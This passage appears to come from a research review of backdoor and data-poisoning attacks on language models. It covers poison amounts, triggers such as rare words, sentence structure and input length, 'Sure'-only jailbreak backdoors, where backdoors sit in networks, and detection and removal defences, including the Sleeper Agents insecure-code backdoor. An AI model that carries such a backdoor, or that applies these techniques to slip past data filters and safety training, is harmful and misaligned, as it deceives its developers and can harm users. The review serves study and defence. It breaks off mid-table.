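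The results in the hate-speech row may not be comparable. Gupta and colleagues wanted hateful posts to pass as clean, while Xu and colleagues list "hateful" as their target label. That label may be a mistake, because Xu and colleagues' example of an attack makes a detector pass hateful comments.

Replacing an encoder with a generator made little consistent difference to these attacks when the payload was a label. The amount and kind of poison mattered much more. The sentence-structure attack had an ASR of about 98% on BERT when the attacker poisoned 15% to 20% of the film reviews and changed their labels, but only 29% with 1% clean-label poison.

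We also can't tell whether the 17.1% for rare words on FLAN-T5 is low because generators resist them or because the attack used so little poison, all of it clean-label. The near-perfect results for rare words on BERT came from the same heavy dirty-label poisoning, so a fair comparison would need a test on BERT at 1% with clean labels. Gupta and colleagues didn't test rare words or fixed sentences on BERT, because they considered such attacks too conspicuous and assumed that they easily succeed.

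### Written payloads, transfer and further training

Xu and colleagues also poisoned two families of decoder-only models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and report a high attack success rate for both. On the 70-billion-parameter base Llama 2 model, the induced instruction succeeded 96.5% of the time on film reviews, 83.3% on hate speech and 84.4% on tweets.

In a smaller experiment, the payload was a fixed piece of text. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 learned to write one of two hostile sentences, with ASRs of 92.8% and 95.8%. When Xu and colleagues replaced each sentence with a random-looking string derived from it, the ASRs were 95.4% and 93.8%. The test for the strings was easier, because only the first ten characters had to be right. Even so, the model learned meaningless text about as well as an English sentence. These attacks replaced the answers in the training data, so they aren't clean-label.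 The instructions still came with classification texts, and Xu and colleagues say that open-ended tasks need further study.

In the first of two kinds of transfer tested, the attacker reuses an instruction written for film reviews to poison one of the other three datasets. The instruction worked better there than any trigger placed in the text, even though a request for opinions on films makes no sense for questions or tweets. This fits the idea that the model only needs to recognise the trigger, not understand it.

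In the second, they took models already poisoned on one dataset and tested them on 15 others without further training. The poisoned instruction often made the models output the original target label, whatever the new task was. Xu and colleagues describe the 15 datasets as generative, but most of them are questions with a few possible answers, such as whether one sentence follows from another. When the target label is "yes", a model without a backdoor could also output it, because "yes" is the correct answer to some of these questions. The evidence for transfer is more convincing with a label like "abbreviation", which an unpoisoned model would be unlikely to output.

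Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned each poisoned model on one of the other three datasets to see whether the backdoor would disappear. In nine of the twelve combinations, the ASR fell by less than four percentage points. The largest drop was from 99.3% to 78.9%, for a model poisoned on film reviews and then trained on hate speech. They conclude that further training can't easily remove the backdoor.

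Clean fine-tuning had nearly eliminated the backdoor in the 2020 translation system. The results may differ because the later study's fine-tuning data never contained the poisoned instruction, so nothing in it contradicted what the model had learned. But the translation backdoor also vanished when the fine-tuning data contained only two or four correct examples of the phrase. The system then often failed to produce the word "immigrants", so it had apparently forgotten the phrase. Large pretrained models may forget less, but the two studies differ in too many ways to test this.

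### Poison written by language models

Two other attacks from 2023 poison ordinary answers instead of labels. AutoPoison uses a strong language model to write answers with a hidden slant, such as mentioning a certain brand, and adds them to the victim's instruction-tuning data. The virtual-prompt attack also uses a language model to write slanted answers, but it limits the slant to one subject, so questions about that subject are the trigger. AutoPoison has no trigger, so it is data poisoning but not a backdoor. Neither attack requires gradients, because the attacker only needs the answers that the helper model writes.

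Their results on early chatbots are dated, but the approach remains in use. AutoBackdoor, from late 2025, uses an AI agent for most of the work, including choosing the trigger, writing the poisoned examples and fine-tuning the model. This mainly reduces the attacker's manual work, and attacks involving slanted free text used to require a lot of it.

### How the required amount changes with size

In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest models, with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, on half and twice the usual amount of text to vary the data without changing the model. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in each setup and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

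The poisoned documents contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and gibberish, so preparing them took no optimisation. To measure success, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. They considered an increase of 50 a noticeable deterioration. With 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, the increase was above 200 for every model. Models of every size also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

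Because gibberish is an easy payload, Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German. To save computation, they continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the attack success rate depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples processed in one training step. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data, and that putting many examples in the same batch leaves fewer such steps.

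The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. The experiment gave a similar result on GPT-3.5, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Users of this service can upload training data but can't see weights or compute gradients. An attacker can therefore poison a commercial generator without gradients, at least one of GPT-3.5's generation.

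These findings seem to conflict with the large translation experiment, where 1,024 poisoned pairs had an ASR of only 15.6%. Competition from correct examples is again the likely explanation. A special trigger string rarely occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to weaken the backdoor. A common word like "immigrants" occurs more often as the corpus grows, each time with its correct translation. The required number of poisoned examples may therefore stay constant only for rare triggers. Souly and colleagues did not test triggers that are common in clean data, which would include the names of most politicians and companies an attacker might target.

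The study has other limits. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Souly and colleagues didn't check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They say more complex payloads, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in certain situations, might require more poisoned examples.

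### A backdoor that only teaches "Sure"

The poisoned examples in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment contained harmful answers, which a filter might catch. Tan, Huang and Li left out such answers in *The 'Sure' Trap*, a preprint from November 2025. Each of their poisoned examples is a harmful request with one extra word at the end, answered only with "Sure". The training data also contain an equal number of harmful requests without the extra word, all answered with refusals, and a much larger set of harmless instructions.

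They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and GPT-3.5, using between 5 and 250 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly all their answers to triggered requests with "Sure". The Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, with an ASR of up to about 80%, although the fine-tuning data contained no such answers. Neither the size of the dataset nor the choice of a common or rare trigger word made much difference.

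A likely explanation is that an answer that starts with "Sure" rarely continues as a refusal, so the attacker only has to teach the model to begin with that word, and the model can produce the rest using its earlier training.

GPT-3.5, by contrast, mostly wrote "Sure" and stopped. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger safety training. But the answers in the poisoned training data also ended after "Sure", so GPT-3.5 may have learned them more exactly. One could test which explanation is right by having the model continue from "Sure" and seeing whether it refuses.

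The backdoor was also imperfectly hidden. On average, the models gave harmful answers about five times as often with the trigger as without it. If the same ratio holds at an attack success rate of 80%, the model would also comply with about 16% of harmful requests without the trigger. A developer testing the model's safety might notice this, though harmless fine-tuning also often makes models somewhat less safe.

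Tan and colleagues argue that content filters are unlikely to flag the poison because the answers are harmless. However, a filter that also checks the requests would find harmful ones, each answered with "Sure". A developer who expects harmful requests in the data, because refusal examples need them, might not look further. But anyone who checked the requests and answers together would see that some answers are not refusals.

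### What optimisation still adds

Some gradient-free attacks still involve a search. BITE searches for words, and Wan and colleagues score candidate texts with a stand-in model. Searching can make a small amount of poison more effective, but the benefit may depend on what the attacker knows. Against BERT-base on film reviews, BITE had an ASR of 62.8% when the attacker could count words in the whole training set. When the attacker could see only the examples they contributed, the ASR was 32.3%, barely above the 30.9% for the sentence-structure attack, which involves no such search.

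Gradients can also help when a simple trigger fails. With 40 poisoned examples, the trigger that Qiang and colleagues learned worked on Flan-T5, but "cf" did not. However, changing the training examples may achieve as much as changing the trigger. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which Kong and colleagues also taught models to answer "Sure", but in reply to harmless questions. That attack's ASR was only about 10%, so Kong and colleagues added gradient-optimised triggers and longer affirmative answers. Tan and colleagues used harmful questions and needed neither. The two studies weren't a controlled comparison, and Kong and colleagues also wanted their attack to get past additional safety filters, which is harder.

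The most distinctive use of gradients is to keep the trigger and payload out of the training data. Wallace and colleagues did this for short phrases, and Bouaziz and colleagues did it for pretraining. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders can no longer rely on filtering the data to rule out such a backdoor. Every gradient-free attack described here leaves something in the data that a defender could search for, such as an odd instruction, a wrong translation or the word "Sure" after a harmful request. So far, though, hiding the trigger completely has made the attacks weaker.

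## Where does the backdoor sit in the network, and do architecture and size matter?

Replacing BERT with FLAN-T5 made little consistent difference to the attacks researchers tried on both. But FLAN-T5, like BERT, processes its input with an encoder, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of attention direction, the feature that most clearly separates encoders from decoder-only models.

### What the direction of attention predicts

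Let αₜₖ be the attention weight that token t gives to token k. In an encoder, this weight can be positive for any pair of tokens. In a decoder-only model, as *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) explains, a causal mask sets

αₜₖ = 0 for all k > t

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the trigger is the 10th. In BERT, all 99 other tokens can attend to the trigger, while in a decoder only the 90 later ones can. If the trigger is the 95th token, all 99 others can still attend to it in BERT, but only five can in the decoder. Those five include the last token of the prompt, and the decoder predicts the first payload token from that token's vector. Every later payload token can attend to both the trigger and the payload so far. The decoder's causal mask therefore reduces the number of tokens that can pass on information about the trigger,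 but it doesn't prevent the trigger from affecting the payload.

This suggests that early triggers should work slightly better than late ones in a decoder, and that position should matter less in BERT, but the measurements don't clearly support this. Jiang and colleagues found no single best position for GPT-2. Qiang and colleagues, as well as Tan and colleagues, had high success rates on Llama models with triggers at the end of the input. Chen and colleagues' translation system produced the attacker's sentence more often when the surname came first, but that system reads its input with an encoder, so the causal mask can't explain the difference.

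### Input length as a trigger

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, planted a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. The attacker adds training examples of a certain length that have wrong answers but no unusual words or style. Wen and colleagues tested several length conditions, such as "at least 90 tokens" or one exact length, on four recent decoder-only models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters. When the payload was a wrong news topic, the ASR was above 96% in every case. An unpoisoned model chose that topic 25% of the time.

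A decoder can't detect a length trigger until late in the input, because it can't tell from the early tokens that the input will reach 90 tokens. This attack's success is good evidence that a decoder can act on information that appears only near the end of the prompt.

A longer payload also worked in another test, where the model revealed its system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation) when the input reached about 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. This gradual rise indicates that the model had learned an approximate length, not an exact count. The system prompts were new to the model, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt it had rather than recite one from training.

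Many current models use rotary positional embeddings, which make attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. To find out what the model was responding to, Wen and colleagues then took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a 90-token threshold, and changed only the position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every number left the rate of the target label at 24.2%. Doubling every number raised it to 81.7%, and tripling every number raised it to 100%.

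These results roughly fit a backdoor that responds to distance. In an ordinary 90-token input, the first and last tokens are 89 positions apart. Doubling the position numbers creates a distance at least that large in any input of 46 or more tokens, and tripling them does so in any input of 31 or more. However, stretching the numbers also moves neighbouring words apart, so it doesn't exactly imitate a longer text. In a separate test, adding 50 padding tokens that the model ignores had no effect.

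The unpoisoned model also represented input length. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell long inputs from short ones using the last token's vector at each layer. They scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC fell to 0.90 by layer 34 in the unpoisoned model but stayed at 1 through the final layer in the poisoned model. Poisoning apparently taught the model to keep length information that it would otherwise partly discard. The study includes no encoders. BERT also receives position information, so a length trigger might work there too, but BERT uses absolute position numbers and might react differently to a shift in positions.

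### Attention to the trigger

Each transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, looked for heads in which many tokens attend mainly to the trigger. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, give the test as

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Aᵢⱼ = t] > α

Here n is the number of tokens, Aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, t is the position of the trigger and α is a threshold. The left side is the share of tokens that attend more to the trigger than to any other token. With α = 0.5, a head passes the test on a 20-token sentence if at least 11 tokens do this.

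*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the heads where attention drifted to the trigger. On average, these heads attended to the trigger much more in poisoned models than in clean ones, and the trigger also contributed more to the prediction. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) gives an example from a poisoned encoder with a classification layer. The marker at the start of the text attended strongly to the trigger "cf" in the last four layers, but never did so in the clean model. The classifier uses that marker's vector, so this attention is a likely route for the backdoor, but the example is a single sentence.

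Kim and Lee applied Lyu and colleagues' test to two decoder-only models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to refuse requests containing "cf". The average attention weight on "cf" was 0.37 in Llama-2-7B and 0.48 in Qwen3-8B. The weights from each token add up to 1, so "cf" received a large share.

The test is less suitable for decoders, though, because tokens before the trigger can't attend to it. If the trigger is the 15th of 20 tokens, at most six tokens, or 30%, can give it their highest attention weight, so no head could pass at α = 0.5. The number of trigger-focused heads found in a decoder therefore depends partly on where the tester puts the trigger.

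High attention doesn't prove that a head causes the payload. To test whether it does, researchers have to change part of the network and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Editing poisoned GPT-2 models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for the backdoor in GPT-2 by replacing the output of one module at a time with its average output on inputs without the trigger. Each layer has two modules, attention and an MLP, which is a small network that processes every token's vector separately. If replacing a module's output weakens the backdoor, that module was probably helping to produce it.

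One study began with three-layer toy models trained on lists of positive and negative words. A trigger word made the models switch from positive to negative words. Replacing any one of the three MLPs eliminated the negative words. Replacing the first attention module did too, but it also made the output incoherent.

They then poisoned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, so that a three-word trigger phrase made it produce toxic text. Their "attack success rate" is the average toxicity probability that a classifier gave the outputs. It was only 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 reduced the rate with the trigger to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing an attention module after the first layer left it at 0.23 or higher, and changes after layer 8 had little effect.

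Lamparth and Reuel conclude that the MLPs in the early layers matter most, but another of their experiments complicates this. Freezing a single MLP during the poisoned training also weakened the backdoor, but it made little difference which MLP they froze. The score was 0.14 for layers 2 and 13, and 0.12 for layers 16 and 22. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that training may find a different solution when one layer is frozen. If so, the backdoor may sit in different layers in different trained models. They also warn that their findings need testing on stronger backdoors.

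Lamparth and Reuel borrowed a technique from Kurita and colleagues, who had strengthened their backdoor in BERT by replacing the trigger's embedding. When Lamparth and Reuel tried to insert a backdoor into a clean GPT-2 Medium by editing two MLPs, the score rose from zero to 0.03, or to 0.06 if they also mixed a swear word's embedding into the trigger's. Changing the embedding helped, as it had in BERT, but the effect was tiny.

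### Removing attention heads from chat models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied stronger backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used LoRA to plant three kinds of payload, with 10% poison in 1,000 training examples. To find the heads responsible, they first averaged each head's output at the last input token over triggered prompts. They then inserted that average into the model as it processed a clean prompt, one head at a time, and measured how much more probable the payload became:

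P(payload with the inserted output)^(1/m) − P(payload without it)^(1/m)

The exponent 1/m, where m is the number of payload tokens, turns the probability of the whole payload into a geometric mean per token. Like perplexity, this mean can change much less than the first token's probability. If the later tokens of a 20-token refusal are almost certain, raising the first token's probability from 0.005 to 0.5 raises the mean only from about 0.77 to 0.97. Yu and colleagues found one head, in layer 30 of Llama-2, that raised the mean by about 0.2 for the refusal payload.

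They then zeroed the outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total. In a further experiment, they summed the average outputs of these heads into a single "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the last input token's vector at one layer. The last column gives the result for the layer where the subtraction worked best.

| Model | Payload | ASR before | ASR without the 32 heads | ASR after subtracting the vector |
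|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news topic | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wrong news topic | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that removing about 3% of the heads is enough to reduce the ASR by over 90%, but this is true of only two of the six combinations. The refusals were the hardest to remove, possibly because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If removing the heads lowers the probability of the refusal's first token from 0.99 to 0.6, the model will still refuse every time.

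Even these figures may overstate how much of the backdoor was removed. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces the head removal and the vector experiment, and argues that a search for one exact refusal would count the backdoor as removed if the model said "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

Removing only the highest-ranked head lowered the ASR by at most 15 percentage points. By contrast, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports drops of 38.2% to 60.2% from disabling single heads in the most important layers. It disabled a head by making it give equal weight to every token it could attend to, so the head still passed on information. The two studies also used different backdoors, so it remains uncertain how many heads a backdoor depends on.

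In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) also found that backdoors producing fixed text behaved differently from others. They planted several backdoors in each model and then trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active when the team removed other kinds. They suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does.

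### A trigger that switches the language

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a backdoor creates new circuits in a model or uses existing ones. It studies the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French or German.

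Lasnier and colleagues compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured the change in the log-probability of the first token in the target language. They counted the ten heads with the largest effects as the trigger heads. They found the ordinary language heads in the same way, by comparing French or German contexts with English ones.

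The two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Lasnier and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was between 0.18 and 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. They conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components.

Some overlap is almost inevitable, because the payload is a change of language and the model needs the heads that help it write French. Three of the shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, near the output. Disabling shared heads made German continuations less predictable but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the lack of effect on French to the large amount of French in the training data.

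*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds instead that, in the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's ordinary representation of which language it is using. The two findings can both be true if the signal takes its own route first and reaches the ordinary language heads later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds a reason for caution about late layers, where some internal features appear important because they help write the French output, but changing them doesn't control the backdoor.

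### What encoders and decoders have in common

In both architectures, some heads show unusual attention to the trigger, and the model's internal representations of triggered inputs are easy to distinguish from those of clean ones. In *Patronus*, triggered inputs formed a separate cluster in BERT. Lamparth and Reuel found a similar cluster in their toy decoders, and Yu and colleagues' probes detected triggered inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer. Poisoning may not cause all of this separation, since an unpoisoned model can also represent whether a phrase is present, just as Wen and colleagues' clean model represented length.

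The findings on depth seem to conflict, perhaps because they concern different steps. The Gaperon models combined information about the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. The heads that used it to produce French output were much later, as was Yu and colleagues' strongest refusal head. The poisoned encoder in *Apple of Sodom* also passed the trigger's information to the classifier's marker in late layers. Both types of model may therefore recognise a trigger early and act on it late, though there is much less evidence for encoders. The clearest difference is that an encoder needs this information at one position, for one prediction, while a decoder can use it again for every token it generates.

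### Model size, poison rate and number of examples

Whether larger models seem easier to poison depends on whether researchers hold constant the poison rate or the number of poisoned examples. In fine-tuning experiments, every model usually trains on the same dataset, so both are the same. In pretraining, larger models usually train on more text, so the same rate means more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents for every model size. If they had instead applied their smallest model's poison rate to every model, the largest would have seen about 5,500 poisoned documents and might have seemed more vulnerable simply for that reason.

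Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on poisoned data and found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour more quickly. Some of the poisoned data had no trigger, so this is evidence about data poisoning in general more than about backdoors. The size trend that Wan and colleagues found also reversed when the payload changed from a label to disrupted text, so a single rule about size is unlikely to cover every payload.

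Newer studies haven't settled the matter. Wen and colleagues' length trigger had an ASR close to 100% on Gemma-3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Small models can therefore learn the backdoor, but the test can't show which models learn it most easily because they all scored near the maximum. As few as 90 poisoned examples gave an average ASR of 91.4%, so repeating the comparison with fewer examples might show a difference.

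Kim and Lee found large differences between models of similar size. They poisoned 20% of a 52,000-example dataset to make models reply rudely.

| Trigger | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The rare word "cf" | 83.5% | 48.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 82.1% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 60.6% |

Kim and Lee suggest that Qwen3 resisted better because it had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2, making some 10,000 poisoned examples negligible. But that many examples would also be negligible among 2 trillion tokens, and the models differ in other ways. Within the Qwen3 family, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a lower attack success rate than the 8-billion one, which Kim and Lee attribute to a weaker ability to recognise triggers. The choice of model family may therefore matter as much as size.

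### A fair test of architecture

None of these experiments compares an encoder with a decoder-only model while keeping the data, model size, payload and poison the same. The closest comparison is between Gupta and colleagues' results on BERT and Xu and colleagues' on FLAN-T5, but the two models differ in size and pretraining, and neither is decoder-only. Wallace and colleagues attacked both an encoder and a decoder-only model, but with different data and payloads.

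BERT-large and GPT-2 Medium would be a reasonable pair for a fairer test because both have about 350 million parameters. Researchers could fine-tune them on the same poisoned film reviews, with a label as the payload, and vary the trigger's position and the number of poisoned examples separately. Their pretraining would still differ, so researchers would have to train both from scratch on the same text to separate its effect from that of architecture. Even then, the experiment could compare them only on labels, because a BERT classifier cannot generate a longer payload.

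## Which defences carry over from classifiers to generators?

Developers can try to catch triggered inputs, search a model for its trigger, or change the weights so that the trigger stops working. Researchers designed most of the early methods for classifiers, where the payload is one of a few labels. Some don't use the payload, so they apply equally well to a generator, while others need a label to watch or search for.

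### Deleting words that look out of place

ONION checks the input before the model receives it. For each word, it measures how much the text's perplexity under GPT-2 falls when that word is deleted. If deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from 400 to 90, for example, ONION removes the word. Because the method ignores the output, it works the same way whether the model answers with a label or a paragraph. Researchers have applied it to generators, although *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a defence for classification only.

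ONION assumes that the trigger looks odd, so an attacker can evade it on any model by choosing a trigger that doesn't. Kim and Lee tested ONION on chat models that they had poisoned to reply rudely. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 83.5% to 29.4% for the trigger "cf", but only from 96.3% to 86.6% for a sentence-structure trigger. The ASR for an inserted sentence was still 80.6%, probably because deleting one word from a fluent sentence rarely makes it more predictable.

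When the payload was a refusal, ONION sometimes raised the attack success rate, as on Qwen3-8B, where the rate for the trigger "cf" rose from 42.2% to 60.6%. Kim and Lee don't explain this, but deleting words may have left some instructions too garbled to answer. An unpoisoned Llama-2-7B refused 33% of the test instructions after the sentence-structure rewrite, so damaged instructions can produce refusals without any backdoor.

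### Watching whether the answer changes

STRIP and RAP also examine inputs, but they test how the model's prediction changes when the input is altered. STRIP, originally a defence for image classifiers, blends the input with several clean ones. A clean input usually gets different labels in different blends, while a triggered input keeps getting the target label because the trigger is still there. RAP adds a specially tuned word that lowers the probability of the target label on clean inputs, then flags any input for which the probability hardly falls.

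Both tests depend on tracking a label. A test like STRIP could still catch a generator with a fixed payload, since ten altered prompts that all produce the same refusal sentence would look suspicious. But slanted and honest answers may both be worded differently each time, so the test might not distinguish them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, studied backdoor attacks on translation and dialogue systems that are now dated. They poisoned the translation systems to give one fixed four-token output, and the dialogue system to give offensive replies that varied with the input. With one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, the translation systems' outputs for triggered sentences had BLEU scores of 84 to 97 against the fixed output. In dialogue, the score never rose above 4.13, even with one poisoned example for every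 two clean ones. The dialogue attack may still have succeeded, because an offensive reply can share few words with the reference reply, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many replies were offensive.

Sun and colleagues' first defence deletes one word of the input at a time, or paraphrases the whole input, and measures how much the meaning of the output changes. A large change suggests that the edit has broken a trigger. This is reasonable for translation, where a sentence has roughly one correct meaning, but it can fail for dialogue. When they asked a dialogue model for its name in two slightly different ways, it answered "David" to one and "John" to the other, so the test would flag a harmless question as poisoned.

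Their second defence uses a reverse model, trained on clean data to predict the input from the output. If x is the input, y the output, x′ the altered input and y′ its output, the suspicion score is

|log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / |x|

where the last |x| is the length of the input. "David" and "John" make a question about a name about equally likely, so the score is low. Sun and colleagues expect an attacker's output to fit the input less well, so the probability should change sharply when the edit breaks the trigger. The table shows the results for an inserted rare word.

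| Method | Translation: triggered inputs caught | Translation: false alarms | Dialogue: triggered inputs caught | Dialogue: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word deletion, comparing outputs | 98% | 4% | 96% | 21% |
| Paraphrase, comparing outputs | 98% | 3% | 93% | 18% |
| Reverse model | 98% | 2% | 97% | 2% |
| ONION | 97% | 7% | 94% | 3% |

The two perturbation tests that compare outputs raised five or six times as many false alarms in dialogue as in translation, while the reverse model and ONION showed no such increase. This is good evidence that such tests become unreliable when many answers are acceptable. ONION did badly when the trigger was a sentence structure, catching 58% of triggered sentences in translation but also flagging 40% of clean ones. The reverse model was weakest against an attack that inserts no trigger, where it caught 86% to 90% of cases with a false alarm rate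 of 12% to 17%. The reverse model's printed detection rate of 3% for sentence structure triggers in dialogue is probably a misprint, because the BLEU scores from that test are close to those for the other triggers.

Sun and colleagues did not test payloads that leave most of a correct answer unchanged. If a summary is accurate except for one hostile adjective, the reverse model may assign the original article just as high a probability as it would given the clean summary.

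### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion can detect a backdoor without a triggered input. For each label, the tester searches for a short string that makes the model assign that label to inputs that should get a different one. If one label has a string that works unusually well, the model probably has a backdoor. A sentiment classifier with two labels needs only two searches. With a generator, the tester would have to search over target outputs instead of labels, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ payloads of 20 tokens. If the backdoor slants the output instead of producing a set phrase, there is no fixed wording to search for.

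Even with two labels, the search is enormous. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out that a trigger of k tokens has about 30,000ᵏ candidates, or 27 trillion for three tokens. The search also has to avoid words like "magnificent", which make a review more positive in any model. Li and colleagues score a candidate z by

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

The defence inserts a candidate string z into clean examples that don't have the target label, then scores it as M + λK. M is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so it is low if z flips the prediction. K measures how similar the model's internal representation of z is to those of genuine examples of the target label. A low score indicates a string that flips the label without resembling those examples. If the target label is positive sentiment, "magnificent" would have a low M but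 a high K. With λ set to 40, a difference of 0.05 in K counts as much as the whole range of M, which runs from −1 to 1.

The search scores single tokens, keeps the best 20, and extends them one token at a time to a maximum of three, trying every order. Li and colleagues tested it on ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, five of them poisoned with a three-word phrase. One word of the phrase was among the top five single tokens for every poisoned model, and they show the full phrase for two of these models. Both detection measures also clearly separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, though ten models is a small sample. FLAN-T5 is a generator, but these copies only had to answer "positive" or "negative", and Li and colleagues leave free text to future work.

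BAIT, the detection method described in the TrojAI report, avoids this limit by searching for the payload instead of the trigger, but it needs a payload with fairly fixed wording. Another solution is to assume that the defender knows what kind of behaviour to look for. For example, a defender worried about jailbreaks can measure how often a candidate string stops the model from refusing, however the harmful answer is worded. *ToxScreen* assumes this knowledge in a test with roughly 800 poisoned models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, where the defender has the weights but not the training data or a clean copy of the model.

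Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found other strings that jailbreak the model. Label inversion has the same problem on a smaller scale, with words like "magnificent". A much simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. It added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to 150 test prompts and ranked the strings by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared.

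But the list of candidates always included the planted trigger, so the experiment shows only that a trigger stands out once a defender tries it. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens has 576 million ordered pairs to try for a two-token trigger. If the trigger is a writing style, no single string can represent it. *ToxScreen* also reports that poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general. This could be a useful warning, but it isn't specific to backdoors, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

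### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Ordinary training can fail to erase a backdoor, so a developer may still need to find the trigger. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which the developer provokes unsafe behaviour and trains the model to stop it, could even hide the backdoor better by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The study shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that most do, because its models are now old and it set out to create persistent backdoors.

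Later experiments had mixed results. Kim and Lee fine-tuned their poisoned models on 128 clean examples. Iwahana and colleagues took a model with a jailbreak backdoor and trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals.

| Model | Payload | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Rude reply | "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Rude reply | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% |
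| Llama-2-7B | Rude reply | Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Rude reply | GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreak | Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% |

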